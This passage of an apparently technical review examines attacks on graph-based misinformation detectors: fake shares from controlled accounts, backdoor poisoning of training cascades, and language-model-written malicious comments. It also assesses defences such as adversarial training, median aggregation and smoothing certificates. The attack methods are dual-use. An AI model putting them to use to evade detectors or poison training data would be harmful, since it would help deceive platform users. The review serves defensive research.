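The added shares explain less of Bi-GCN's result than they appear to. Zhu and colleagues ran a separate test on detectors that use the text of the posts in the tree. Before the attack, Bi-GCN misclassified 12% of the PolitiFact stories in that test. Adding posts with no text raised this to 14%, posts with randomly copied text to 20%, and posts with chosen text to 91%. The error rate for the version of UPFD with a GCN rose from 10% to 13%, 19% and 95% respectively. Shares without text therefore had almost no effect on these text-based versions. This fits the earlier evidence that such detectors get most of their accuracy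 from words and little from the shape of the tree.

Where the fake posts were attached also made little difference in some cases. Against the GCN version of UPFD, with the accounts' past posts as features, GAFSI reached 84% on PolitiFact. The rate was still 79% when every fake post replied directly to the story, but it fell to 37% when the posts were attached at random places in the tree.

Zhu and colleagues found that, among stories with fewer than 100 sharers, those with more sharers were harder to flip, even when the attack's budget grew with the story. The effect seemed weaker for detectors that take trees as input. They also found that each extra share had less effect as the budget grew. They suggest that the attack picks its most influential accounts first, and that each account has less influence in a larger crowd.

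### Campaigns that also use neighbouring stories

In *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information*, Zeng, Peng and Li (2025) say that earlier attacks took too little account of the stories around a target. Their attack, SI2AF, divides the graph into communities and uses three learning programs to spread shares over the target and related stories. The attacker does not know the detector's weights. They use the same numbers of accounts and targets as Wang and colleagues.

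SI2AF's success rate on fake stories from PolitiFact ranged from 28% against Bi-GCN to 41% against GAT and GraphSAGE. On fake stories from GossipCop, it ranged from 21% against GraphSAGE to 90% against GAT. SI2AF beat the best rival attack on fake stories by 1 to 11 percentage points. The average improvement of 16.71% that Zeng and colleagues report is relative, so a rise from 80% to 90% would count as 12.5%.

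Popularity protected fake stories less against SI2AF than against Wang and colleagues' attack. Against GraphSAGE on PolitiFact, SI2AF succeeded with 44% of the fake stories that had fewer than 10 shares and 35% of those that had at least 100. The success rate of Wang and colleagues' attack fell from 38% to 24% in the same comparison. In their own paper, it fell from 21% to 3%, but the attack used ten accounts instead of 170. A widely shared story that withstands ten accounts may therefore still be vulnerable to a few hundred.

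AdRumor-RL, an earlier attack with a different aim, comes from *Interpretable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Attacking against Graph-based Rumor Detection* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2022). It assumes that a platform ranks posts by suspicion and removes those at the top. The attacker controls a random 20% of authors, can see the detector's output but not its design, and adds 20 to 80 links. A learned scoring rule chooses each link using features such as the size of a community and how suspicious its posts look. The detector is a GNN that treats different kinds of link separately.

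Lyu and colleagues measure the damage with a ranking score from 0 to 100, which is higher when the attacker's most influential rumours are near the top of the list. Sixty links lowered the score from 63.5 to 36.2 on Twitter and from 45.1 to 34.4 on PHEME. Eighty links lowered it only from 58.7 to 53.2 on Weibo. Random links lowered it by 1.1 to 2.3 points in these three tests. On Twitter, the first 30 links caused nearly all of the drop.

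Pushing one rumour out of the top hundred does not always help the attacker, because the post that replaces it may be another of the attacker's rumours. A link that makes one post look more innocent can also make its new neighbours look more suspicious. The attacker in this experiment has the advantage of controlling a fifth of all authors, which is a large share. The detector also has an advantage, because the targets come from its own training data, where it had already seen the correct labels.

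### Why the success rates disagree

Zhu and colleagues reran Wang and colleagues' attack, and Zeng and colleagues reran both that attack and GAFSI. The results for fake stories are hard to reconcile:

| Attack | Dataset and detector | Original paper | Rerun by Zhu and colleagues | Rerun by Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' | PolitiFact, GCN | 92% | 97% | 21% |
| | PolitiFact, GAT | 33% | 43% | 30% |
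| | GossipCop, GCN | 64% | 63% | 78% |
| | GossipCop, GAT | 21% | 21% | 80% |
| GAFSI | PolitiFact, GCN | 100% | – | 28% |
| | PolitiFact, Bi-GCN | 91% | – | 19% |
| | GossipCop, Bi-GCN | 63% | – | 49% |

The differences go in both directions, and they change which detector looks most robust. On GossipCop's fake stories, GAT resisted the attack best in Wang and colleagues' test but was the easiest to mislead in Zeng and colleagues' rerun. Wang and colleagues' result is therefore not good evidence that attention makes a detector robust.

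The budget could explain much of GAFSI's drop. Zhu and colleagues' data and split appear to match the smaller PolitiFact collection that Dou and colleagues used, in which the average story has about 130 sharers. GAFSI could therefore add about 130 shares per story, about as many as the average story already has. In the larger graph that Zeng and colleagues used, the average story has about 1,850 sharers, and the attack had only 170 accounts. If each account shares the target once, the attack adds about 9% to the average story's sharers.

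Wang and colleagues' original budget is even smaller. Their formula limits shares across the whole campaign, so 350 shares over 62 targets is an average of fewer than six per target. Zeng and colleagues limit the number of accounts and restart from the clean graph for each target, so an attack can reuse every account.

A lack of chosen text may also have contributed to the drop against Bi-GCN. In Zhu and colleagues' test, GAFSI needed chosen text to mislead the version of that detector that uses text. Zeng and colleagues define their attacks as changes to a user-post graph and don't say whether their rerun of GAFSI added text. If it added only shares, a low success rate would be expected from Zhu and colleagues' result.

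The fall from 92% to 21% is harder to explain, because both papers used the same graph and the same numbers of accounts and targets. The attack itself may have differed. The 92% comes from accounts that shared other stories, whereas Zeng and colleagues describe the method as linking accounts to the target itself. In a small comparison with 25 accounts on PolitiFact and 250 on GossipCop, Wang and colleagues found that sharing the target directly worked better against GAT but worse against the GCN and GraphSAGE. That would fit the GCN's fall on PolitiFact and GAT's rise on GossipCop, but not the GCN's rise on GossipCop.

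The detectors also differed. Wang and colleagues' GCN was 83% accurate on GossipCop before the attack, while Zeng and colleagues' was 94%. Two networks with the same design can learn to rely on different evidence, so an attack that works on one may not work on the other.

Finally, there are the errors that existed before the attack. If e₀ is the error rate before an attack and e₁ the rate after it, and the attack corrects no mistakes by accident, then the proportion of correct verdicts that it overturned is

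(e₁ − e₀) / (1 − e₀)

For DECOR on PolitiFact's fake stories, this is (0.92 − 0.18)/0.82, or 90%, so the headline figure is about right. For UPFD with GAT, it is (0.48 − 0.27)/0.73, or 29%, far less than the 48% in the table. Only Zhu and colleagues report the error rate before the attack for exactly the stories they attacked.

Zeng and colleagues' Bi-GCN was 81% accurate on PolitiFact with no attack. GAFSI's 19% equals the detector's ordinary error rate, so the attack may have achieved nothing. However, random shares gave only 10% on the same fake stories, which suggests that GAFSI had some effect.

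Wei and colleagues, in their 2026 survey of language models and misinformation, call for tests that take the attacker's budget into account. That would help, but a fair comparison should also use the same trained detector and the same targets, and count only the targets that the detector judged correctly before the attack. Otherwise, readers can't tell from 92% in one paper and 28% in another which attack is stronger or which detector is weaker.

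### Poisoned training cascades

The campaigns described so far do not alter the training data. *Backdoor Attack on Propagation-based Rumor Detectors* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker who does so to plant a backdoor, a pattern that makes the trained detector give the attacker's chosen label. The detector works normally when the pattern is absent.

The attacker does not know the detector's design but can alter 5% of the training cascades that do not already have the chosen label, or about 25 cascades on Twitter16. The attacker adds posts equal to a tenth of each cascade's size and changes its label to the chosen one. After training, the attacker adds posts equal to a fifth of a target cascade's size, or about 50 for the average Twitter16 cascade, and the detector should then give it the chosen label.

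The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time against both Bi-GCN and EBGCN on Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME. Its success rate against GAT was lower, at 68% on Twitter16 and 86% on Twitter15. The attack had little effect on the accuracy of Bi-GCN and EBGCN on ordinary cascades, so a platform that checked only that accuracy would see little sign of it. Bi-GCN's accuracy fell by less than one point on two collections and rose slightly on the third, while EBGCN's fell by at most 3.2 points.

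The chosen label was "non-rumour" on Twitter16 and PHEME, which would let a rumour go undetected. On Twitter15 it was "false rumour", so the same technique could also discredit a true post.

Jin and colleagues suggest that EBGCN failed because the added posts resemble the posts they answer, so its link weights did not mark them as suspect. A method that treats similarity as a sign of reliability can rely on an attacker's posts if they imitate the conversation.

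The content of the added posts again mattered far more than their links. When Jin and colleagues gave the posts randomly chosen features, the attack's success rate against a GCN dropped below 2% on all three collections. When they kept the generated features but attached the posts at random, the success rate stayed above 95%. Four older attacks that mainly rearrange links mostly failed, although one reached 69% on PHEME.

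This attack is less alarming than its success rate suggests, partly because the attacker must be able to change training labels, which someone who only posts and shares normally can't do. The attack is therefore a better model of a contaminated public dataset than of a campaign on a platform. The added posts are also lists of numbers produced by a network, and Jin and colleagues leave turning them into sensible text to future work. So nobody has yet shown that a person could write replies with the same effect.

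They also leave defences to future work. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (2024) offers one for graphs in general. The defence drops links at random and looks for nodes whose predictions change unusually often, since the prediction for a poisoned node depends heavily on its link to the planted pattern. On Cora and PubMed, two networks of scientific papers, more than 90% of the nodes it flagged were poisoned, and it found more than 80% of the poisoned nodes. Training the model to ignore the pattern then brought the attack's success rate close to zero, with little effect on accuracy.

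This might not work as well on cascades, because Jin and colleagues spread their pattern over many separate posts. Dropping a few links would leave most of the pattern in place and might hardly change the prediction. Bi-GCN deletes random links during training, but that did not stop the backdoor.

There is still little research on poisoned cascades. Under this heading, Wei and colleagues' survey cites one attack that plants patterns in cascades, one study of provable robustness and one study of fake résumés on job sites. In their campaign studies, Wang, Zhu and Zeng and their colleagues all assume that the detector learned from clean data, so they do not test what happens when a platform retrains on fake shares left by an evasion attack.

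### Training against a simulated attacker

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. It repeatedly attacks the detector during training and teaches it to give the right label anyway. In general form, the aim is

min_θ max_(G′) L( f_θ(G′), y )

G′ is any version of the record that the attacker could produce within the budget, y is the correct label, θ stands for the detector's weights and L is the loss. The inner step searches for the added shares that increase the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

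Yang and colleagues applied this idea to rumours. According to Lyu and colleagues, the method builds a graph of users, tweets and comments, and trains a GCN against simulated rumour producers, which can repost, follow and comment only through accounts they control. This restriction is sensible because training against changes no attacker could make would waste some of the detector's capacity.

The quality of the simulated attacker limits how well this training can protect a detector. Inspired by Yang and colleagues' work, Lyu and colleagues tested some simple attacks that randomly connect good users to rumours or rumour posters to ordinary posts. Sixty such links on Twitter lowered the ranking score by 6.5 points, compared with 27.3 for AdRumor-RL. A detector trained only against the simple links would be unprepared for AdRumor-RL's attacks. Lyu and colleagues did not attack a detector trained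 by Yang and colleagues' method, so their results don't show how well it would have held up.

Zeng and colleagues retrained five detectors on graphs that contained SI2AF's fake shares, and report that this improved robustness by 41.54% on average. This percentage is the reduction in how far an attack lowers the detector's estimated probability that a fake story is fake, not a gain in accuracy. For example, if an attack used to lower that estimate by 50 points and now lowers it by 29, the improvement is 42%.

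The estimates after retraining were still much lower than before the attack:

| Average estimate that GossipCop's fake stories are fake | GAT | GCN | GraphSAGE | Bi-GCN | GCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.1% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 83.9% | 87.3% |
| Wang and colleagues' attack | 63.0% | 68.4% | 70.9% | 61.4% | 58.2% |
| GAFSI | 72.9% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 65.1% | 60.7% |
| SI2AF | 56.4% | 60.5% | 61.8% | 53.7% | 56.2% |

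GCAN is another detector that uses attention. Zeng and colleagues emphasise that every average stays above 50%, but a detector could average 56% and still misjudge half the stories, for example by giving half of them 90% and the other half 22%. They don't report success rates after retraining, which would show whether the detector got most stories right.

The reported results also cover only fake stories. Retraining could have made the detectors more likely to label any story fake, which would raise every number in the table while mislabelling more real stories. To rule this out, we would need the error rate on real stories before and after retraining.

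The larger problem is that the test appears to reuse stories from training. Zeng and colleagues' algorithm attacks each target post, keeps the new shares and retrains the detector on the resulting graph. The retraining minimises a loss over all posts and their labels, including the targets, and they describe no separate set of stories for the test that follows. On this description, the detector was trained on the test stories with their correct labels and the same kind of fake shares around them, so some of the improvement may come from memorisation.

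Some evidence suggests that the benefit of retraining extends beyond the attack used for it. The retrained detectors kept their averages above 50% against three other attacks whose shares were not used in the retraining. But these attacks were weaker than SI2AF to begin with, and they had the same targets.

Zeng and colleagues also don't describe letting the attacker adapt. Suppose retraining teaches a detector to ignore the ten accounts that the hoaxer used for the bridge story. The hoaxer sees that the story is being flagged again and switches to ten other accounts. To test the defence convincingly, researchers would train the detector on one set of stories, freeze it, and then train a new attack against it using stories and accounts that were not in its training data. If the attack's success rate stayed low, the defence would have taught the detector something more general than a list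 of bad accounts.

### Watching accounts with good histories

Wang and colleagues recommend that platforms watch seemingly good accounts as closely as bots, since a history of sharing real news makes an account useful to an attacker. They also suggest watching what a suspicious post's sharers do elsewhere, because the accounts in their main tests never had to add a share of the target post. They did not test either measure.

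Most accounts with good histories are honest, so even an accurate monitor can flag mostly honest accounts. In the PolitiFact graph, the simulated attacker controlled 170 of 276,277 accounts. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the controlled accounts and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It would flag 153 controlled accounts and about 2,760 honest ones, so only one flag in nineteen would be correct. Suspending every flagged account would be unfair and would remove evidence that the detector needs. Giving flagged accounts less weight would be gentler, but honest people who share a lot of reliable news would then count for less too.

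Accounts that act together would be easier to spot than single ones, although honest groups also coordinate. An attacker who doubles the number of accounts sharing a story has to coordinate many accounts at once, and Wang and colleagues expected this weakness to protect propagation trees. Zhu and colleagues leave making their attack less noticeable to future work, so their high success rates come from a campaign that no monitor was trying to catch.

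Bot detectors can also be attacked. *RoBCtrl* (2025) targets ones that are themselves GNNs by controlling how bots interact with other accounts. According to the paper, an attacker would not normally see the platform's graph or the detector's design, which rules out many standard methods. This also applies to the other simulations. Wang and colleagues' attacker sees the graph, so their results are closer to a worst case for that number of accounts.

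Their last suggestion is to run several different detectors, since none was robust to everything. Zhu and colleagues' results allow a rough check. UPFD with GAT misjudged 48% of PolitiFact's fake stories under GAFSI, the lowest rate of the eight detectors. If all eight were tested with the same fake shares, at most 48% of the fake stories can have been misjudged by all of them. A platform that flagged a story whenever any detector classed it as fake would therefore have caught at least 52% of the fake stories. On GossipCop, where GAT misjudged 23%, it would have caught at least 77%.

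That rule increases false alarms. Before any attack, the eight detectors each misjudged between 4% and 14% of PolitiFact's real stories. The rule would wrongly flag 14% of these stories if the detectors' mistakes overlapped as much as possible, and 83% if they never overlapped. An attacker could also exploit the rule to make a true story look false, since fooling one of the eight detectors would be enough.

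## Simulated campaigns that add comments

Zhu and colleagues' fake shares seriously harmed text-based detectors only when the attacker also chose the words. A hoaxer can add words to the record by replying, which requires an account but no control over the post. Ten replies agreeing with the post would make Dee's link to the traffic camera one reply among thirteen.

Some of the detectors in these tests take the replies as a tree, as Bi-GCN does. Others, such as dEFEND, a 2019 detector that appears in several of the studies, take a news story and a plain list of comments. dEFEND learns which comments to weigh together with which parts of the story, so where a hoaxer replies in the conversation does not affect its output.

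### The first generated comments, and copied ones

Le, Wang and Lee (2020) carried out the first prominent study, *MALCOM*. They trained a network to write comments that looked genuine, stayed on topic and pushed a detector towards a chosen label. With full access to one detector, they made it output "real" 98% of the time on GossipCop and 97% of the time on PHEME. They then tried the same comments on five detectors, including dEFEND, without access to their weights or design. These detectors output "real" 88% to 96% of the time on GossipCop and 76% to 89% of the time on PHEME.

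These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The five detectors were only 61% to 78% accurate before the attack, and the attacker had their training data. In the main test, the attacker's comments were the only ones on the story. The baseline rate, apparently measured without an attack, was already 50% to 65%. On PHEME, the rate for dEFEND rose from 54% to 76%, so the attack changed about 47% of the verdicts that could still change.

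Le and colleagues also tested their attack on stories that already had up to 20 genuine comments. When they had full access to the detector and added four malicious comments for every ten genuine ones, the attack's success rate stayed at 80% or more.

The simplest attack tested for comparison copied a genuine comment from a similar story that had the label the attacker wanted, and pasted it under the target. It generated no text and succeeded against the same five detectors 64% to 82% of the time.

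Koren, Underwood and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, improved on the copying by selecting influential comments. They measured how far each genuine comment moved a detector's estimate for its own story, compared with having no comments, then reused influential ones under stories with the opposite label. In tests on GossipCop and PolitiFact against three detectors, a single copied comment matched or beat MALCOM in nearly every case. They counted only stories that the detector had judged correctly before the attack, so existing errors do not inflate their rates.

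They also report that synthetic comments can be identified with 99% accuracy. A copied comment would pass such a check because a person wrote it.

### Replies written by language models

Luo and colleagues (2024) designed an attack on propagation trees in which a language model writes replies that are on topic but differ in content from the source post. The attack attaches these replies where they should have most influence and stops once the detector classifies the rumour as a non-rumour. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SINCon*, ran this attack with GPT-3.5 and a budget of 50 replies per rumour. The average cascade in their data has 1,111 posts on Twitter and 816 on Weibo, so 50 replies add only about 5%, whereas GAFSI could double the number of sharers.

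The table shows accuracy when the attacker used the target detector itself to design the attack. SINCon is Zhang and colleagues' defence.

| Detector | Twitter: no attack | attacked | attacked, with SINCon | Weibo: no attack | attacked | attacked, with SINCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-GCN | 89.8% | 76.0% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 64.6% | 87.0% |
| GACL | 87.5% | 53.5% | 82.5% | 92.0% | 49.3% | 85.4% |
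| GARD | 89.2% | 68.5% | 77.1% | 93.1% | 71.9% | 82.3% |

GACL did worst, so its training on altered lists of numbers evidently did not prepare it for these replies.

GACL's 49% accuracy on Weibo probably means that it missed nearly all the rumours. The attack targets only rumours, which make up half of the collection. If the accuracy covers the whole test set, GACL could score about 46% from the untouched non-rumours alone.

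Hiding a detector's design protected some detectors but not others. On Weibo, GARD stayed at least 90% accurate when the attacker designed the replies using Bi-GCN or GACL instead of GARD itself. Bi-GCN's accuracy on Weibo fell even further, to 58% when the attacker used GACL and 56% when the attacker used GARD.

SINCon is designed to stop any one post from having much more influence than the others. It makes two copies of each training cascade, blanking the best-connected tenth of the posts in one and the least connected tenth in the other. Contrastive learning then pulls both copies towards the original. The method needs no examples of malicious replies. Across all the combinations that Zhang and colleagues tested, it raised accuracy under attack by 16.6 points on average and lowered accuracy on clean data by about 1.4 points.

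But SINCon and the attack rank posts by the same formula, which uses only the number of links. The defence therefore fits this attacker's way of choosing where to reply, and an attacker who chose differently would be a harder test. Evening out influence is also a drawback when one reply settles the matter, as Dee's does.

### How much of the damage needs persuasion

*On the Risk of Evidence Pollution for Malicious Social Text Detection* (Wan, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compares thirteen ways of manipulating the comments under a post, using seven detectors and ten datasets. The datasets cover hate speech and sarcasm as well as rumours and fake news. The largest average loss was a 14.4% drop in dEFEND's F1.

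For dEFEND, the content of the added comments made surprisingly little difference:

| Change to the comments | Average relative loss of accuracy, dEFEND |
|---|---|
| Removing half of them | 4.5% |
| Repeating one comment five times | 10.1% |
| Model-written comments, no instruction to mislead | 10.3% |
| Model-written comments that oppose the post | 10.2% |
| Model-written comments meant to make the post credible | 11.4% |

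Repeating an existing comment did nearly as much harm as adding new ones written to deceive, and comments against the post did about as much harm as comments in its favour. Much of dEFEND's loss therefore seems to come from being given a set of comments unlike those it was trained on, and CAMERED had the same weakness. Not every detector that reads comments has it, though. GET, a graph-based detector, lost only 1.1% when half the comments were missing and 2.5% when one comment was repeated.

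### CogniDir's three categories

In *CogniDir*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) think that defences fail because they treat all malicious comments alike. The researchers divide these comments into three categories. Fact distortion means inventing details, such as a number of casualties at the bridge. Logical confusion means drawing a conclusion that only sounds as if it follows. Emotional manipulation means using fear, conspiracy or personal anecdote to turn readers away from the evidence.

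No existing dataset labels comments in this way, so Tong and colleagues had three language models (Mistral-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen-32B) write comments of each kind for real posts. Two annotators checked 540 of the comments and accepted 90.6% as relevant, natural and true to their category. The detector uses BERT to represent the story and each comment, compares them through an attention layer and then classifies the story.

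The first round of training uses the three categories equally. After each round, CogniDir tests the detector separately on each category and calculates a vulnerability score:

s_j = −a_j · log q_j − (1 − a_j) · log(1 − q_j)

Here a_j is the detector's accuracy on category j, and q_j is the probability it typically gives to the correct label (the geometric mean over the test posts). The category's share of the malicious comments in the next round is

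p_j = (s_j + 1) / Σ(s_k + 1)

Each post can receive six comments. CogniDir multiplies each share by six, rounds down and assigns any remaining comments to the shares with the largest fractional parts.

At the start of training, the detector was 82% accurate on fact distortion, 69% on logical confusion and 59% on emotional manipulation. Suppose the typical probabilities were 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50. The scores are then 0.49, 0.64 and 0.69, and the shares are 31%, 34% and 35%. For six comments, that gives 1.85, 2.04 and 2.11, which round down to one, two and two. The remaining comment goes to fact distortion, so each category gets two comments, as before.

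With six places, the split changes only if the largest share exceeds the smallest by more than a sixth. In this example, emotional manipulation would need a score of about 1.4 to change the split. For that to happen, the detector would have to give the correct label a typical probability of around 10% in that category while still getting 59% of the posts right.

Another flaw is that the score can be the same for a category the detector classifies well and one it nearly always gets wrong. An accuracy of 0.9 with a typical probability of 0.9 gives a score of 0.33, and so does an accuracy of 0.1 with a typical probability of 0.1. This may not have mattered in practice, since the reported accuracies started at 59% and rose.

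So it is unclear why the resampling should matter as much as Tong and colleagues' own test of the method's parts suggests. On Weibo16, the F1 under attack was 0.792 without malicious comments in training and 0.945 with the full method. It fell to 0.821 when they replaced the vulnerability scores with random ones, and to 0.855 when they used softmax, another standard formula, to turn the scores into shares. But softmax would also give two comments per category in the example above. Either the real scores were far more extreme than those in the example, or something other than the published rule accounts for the difference.

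During training, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst categories shrank from 23 points to 8. Final accuracy was 90% on fact distortion, 83% on logical confusion and 82% on emotional manipulation. Ordinary training on all three categories could also have narrowed the gap, because the weakest category had the most room to improve.

### CogniDir's results

The next table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for fake and real posts. The attack mixes all three categories. "Retrained" means the training data included malicious comments.

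| Collection and condition | CogniDir | dEFEND | GenFEND | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo16, original comments | 0.955 | 0.902 | 0.915 | 0.831 |
| Weibo16, attacked | 0.792 | 0.727 | 0.578 | 0.282 |
| Weibo16, retrained and attacked | 0.945 | 0.745 | 0.867 | 0.716 |
| Weibo20, original comments | 0.936 | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.823 |
| Weibo20, attacked | 0.728 | 0.557 | 0.640 | 0.367 |
| Weibo20, retrained and attacked | 0.947 | 0.585 | 0.761 | 0.541 |
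| RumourEval-19, original comments | 0.822 | 0.648 | 0.662 | 0.553 |
| RumourEval-19, attacked | 0.552 | 0.407 | 0.456 | 0.343 |
| RumourEval-19, retrained and attacked | 0.812 | 0.687 | 0.606 | 0.412 |

Tong and colleagues report that existing detectors lose more than 18% on average, a figure from a comparison on Weibo16 that tested dEFEND against each category separately. The mixed attack did more damage, lowering the scores of the five existing neural detectors they tested by an average of 30 points on Weibo16, 29 on Weibo20 and 25 on RumourEval-19.

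CogniDir stays above 0.94, as claimed, for each category on Weibo16 and for the mixed attack on both Weibo collections. On RumourEval-19, the only English collection, it scored 0.812 on a test set of 55 posts. The Weibo test sets are also small (182 and 296 posts), but three repeated runs gave nearly the same averages.

Qwen2.5-32B's fall from 0.831 to 0.282 is less reliable. Those scores come from a setting with some randomness in the model's answers. When Tong and colleagues had the model always choose the most probable answer, it fell from 0.805 to 0.495. Calling every Weibo16 post fake would also score 0.278, almost the same as Qwen's 0.282, so the comments may have led Qwen to label nearly every post fake, including true ones, rather than made false posts look true. It is also unclear how Qwen recovered to 0.716, since Tong and colleagues say they did no task-specific training on the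 language models.

In the same study, the rate of successful attacks rose from 14.5% with no malicious comments to 28.7% with three. The study defines a successful attack as one that overturns a correct verdict, so the rate with no malicious comments should be zero. If 14.5% is the ordinary error rate, three comments overturned about 17% of the correct verdicts.

A more serious worry is that the retrained detector may have learned to treat each comment as evidence against what it argues. In Tong and colleagues' examples, the malicious comments cast doubt on true stories and support false ones, so a detector can score very well on such data this way. That would help to explain why CogniDir scored higher on Weibo20 with malicious comments after retraining than with the original comments before it. But the detector would then fail badly on honest comments, because it would count Dee's objection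 as evidence that the bridge had fallen. Testing the retrained detector on untouched comments would settle this, but Tong and colleagues appear to report such scores only for detectors before retraining.

They did find signs of a related shortcut. When Qwen alone wrote the comments for both training and testing, CogniDir reached 0.924 on RumourEval-19, compared with 0.822 on the original comments. They suspected that it had learned to recognise Qwen's style, so they used three models in the main tests, but the same three wrote both the training and the test comments.

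### Attacks outside the training categories

Nobody seems to have published an independent rerun of CogniDir. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly test it on comments generated by other language models or with other prompts, or on malicious comments posted by people. The models in these experiments are also much less capable than those of late 2026. A current model would probably write more convincing comments and might be harder to mislead as a detector, but these experiments did not test either possibility.

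Koren and colleagues' copied comments would be a good test of CogniDir, since they need not fit any of its categories. An honest remark about one story becomes an attack only when someone copies it under another. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues found no defence aimed directly at this kind of attack, and conclude that current defences mostly cover local, predefined attacks. An easier test would be to train CogniDir on two of its categories and attack it with the third. If it stayed accurate, it would have learned something about malicious comments in general.

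SINCon offers some evidence that a defence can work without being trained on malicious replies. But Zhang and colleagues tested it against only one kind of attack, and they too leave other kinds to future work.

### Discounting comments, or ignoring them

A platform could instead filter out suspicious comments before they reach the detector, but this would also remove some genuine ones. Le and colleagues tried a spelling check, and about a third of the genuine comments they had copied failed it. They also trained a classifier to recognise MALCOM's comments, which flagged around 70% of them and 30% of the comments written by people.

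Suppose the bridge post has 20 genuine comments and 8 malicious ones. That classifier would leave about 14 genuine and 2 or 3 malicious. It would cut the hoaxer's share of the comments from 29% to about 15%, but also remove about six genuine ones, possibly including Dee's. Human moderators might not do better. In a small test, people recognised a MALCOM comment as machine-written 61% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

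Wan and colleagues tried three defences. One filtered out machine-written text, another split the comments into groups, ran the detector on each and took the majority verdict, and the third kept updating the detector after experts had corrected its mistakes. Updating worked best, but it needs a steady supply of corrected labels, and it is unclear when to stop. Voting needs no retraining, but the platform has to run the detector once per group.

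Detectors that ignore comments are immune to these attacks, and they are nearly as accurate on clean benchmark data. Wan and colleagues tested two language models, BERT and DeBERTa, with and without comments. Averaged over the ten datasets, comments raised BERT's accuracy by about 0.6 points and DeBERTa's by 0.4. On the four rumour datasets, both models did slightly better without comments.

Model-written comments lowered BERT's average accuracy by about 7.6 points. On those figures, BERT would be more accurate without comments once attackers targeted more than about 7% of posts. That threshold could be much higher for a detector that gains more accuracy from comments or, like GET, loses less under attack.

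In Song and colleagues' Weibo tests, early reposts added about six points. The benchmarks probably understate how much comments help, because a model can often recognise a familiar event from the post's wording alone. For a new rumour, the replies may be the only place where anyone has checked the claim. The hoaxer also controls everything that a detector sees if it reads only the post.

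## What can be proved about resistance to added posts

A defence that withstands every attack its developers tried may still fail against a new one. A robustness certificate is a proof that no manipulation up to a stated size can change a detector's classification of a given post. Such proofs are difficult for ordinary GNNs because these networks repeatedly average over neighbours, and one neighbour can change an average greatly.

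### Why one added post can outweigh ten

Suppose a post has ten neighbours that each score 1 on some feature. Adding one neighbour that scores −10 lowers the mean from 1 to 0, but the median, or middle value, stays at 1.

Statisticians measure this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad values that can shift a result by an arbitrarily large amount. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) applied it to GNNs in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*. If a node has n genuine neighbours and m added ones, the fraction of bad values is m/(n + m). A graph convolutional network takes a weighted mean, which a single bad value can shift by any amount, so its breakdown point is 1/(n + 1), the lowest possible. The median has a breakdown point of 1/2. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed percentage of the highest and lowest values before averaging, has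 one between these two.

They also tested how often changing one link is enough to change a prediction. They trained a two-layer network to classify scientific papers in two citation networks, Cora and Citeseer. For each paper, they tried every way of adding or deleting one of its own links. Adding a link could change the prediction for 80% of the papers in Cora and 85% in Citeseer, while deleting one could do so for only 14% in each.

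The breakdown point applies when attackers can make added values as extreme as they like. If scores can only be 0 or 1, it takes ten added zeros to bring the mean of ten ones down to 0.5, and a post with 100 neighbours that all score 1 needs 100 added zeros. This may partly explain why widely shared stories were usually harder to flip in the simulated campaigns. The median does no better than the mean with such scores, since it also reaches 0.5 after ten zeros. Replacing the mean helps only if an added post can have more extreme features than the honest ones.

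Robust aggregation replaces the mean with something like the median. On undamaged Cora data, the median was about as accurate as the mean (87.0% against 86.6%). Chen, Li and colleagues ran a standard attack that changed one to five links, and averaged the accuracies with more weight on the larger attacks. When the attack changed the target's own links, this average was 31% with the median and 14% with the mean. The median's advantage was probably limited because the average Cora paper has only about four links, so five added links outnumber the original ones.

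The source post of a rumour with hundreds of direct replies would be better protected than a paper with four links, but the rest of the tree would not, because most replies have the source as their only neighbour. Bi-GCN also averages all its rows at the end, and that average has the same low breakdown point regardless of the earlier layers.

A high breakdown point also doesn't guarantee that the verdict will stay the same. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) introduces a smoother median whose breakdown point approaches 1/2, and explains that an ordinary median stays within the range of the honest values as long as fewer than half the values are bad. But that range can include both verdicts. If the honest scores are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the median is 1. Adding two zeros changes it to 0, even though only two of the seven values are bad.

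The median can also discard a correct objection. In the bridge cascade, Ann's reply and the source post score 0 and Dee's objection scores 1, so the median over Ann's neighbourhood is 0 and the objection never reaches the source post. With the average, it reached the source post with a strength of 0.12.

### A certificate from random deletion

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one with a certificate. The smoothed classifier runs the original on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the majority verdict. Several rumour detectors delete parts of cascades during training, but smoothing by deletion also does this each time the detector judges a post.

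The method could always keep a cascade's source post and keep each of the other posts with probability p. Let q be the share of the resulting thinned copies that the detector classifies correctly. Suppose a hoaxer then adds r posts to the cascade and leaves the original ones unchanged.

1. A thinned copy contains none of the added posts with probability (1 − p)^r.
2. Copies without added posts are just like thinned copies of the original cascade, so the detector gets a share q of them right.
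3. In the worst case, it gets all the other copies wrong. The correct label still receives at least (1 − p)^r · q of the votes.
4. The verdict is safe if this is more than half, which means

q > 1 / ( 2 · (1 − p)^r )

If p is 0.1 and r is 3, (1 − p)^r is 0.729, so any share above 0.686 is safe. The proof doesn't depend on the wording of the added posts, so it covers copied comments, emotional comments and anything a future language model might write.

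Because q can't exceed 1, (1 − p)^r must itself be more than one half. This limits r to less than log 2 / −log(1 − p), however good the detector is:

| Chance of keeping each post | Most added posts a certificate can cover | Average replies kept out of 30 | Average replies kept out of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 3 | 80 |
| 0.03 | 22 | 0.9 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 68 | 0.3 | 8 |

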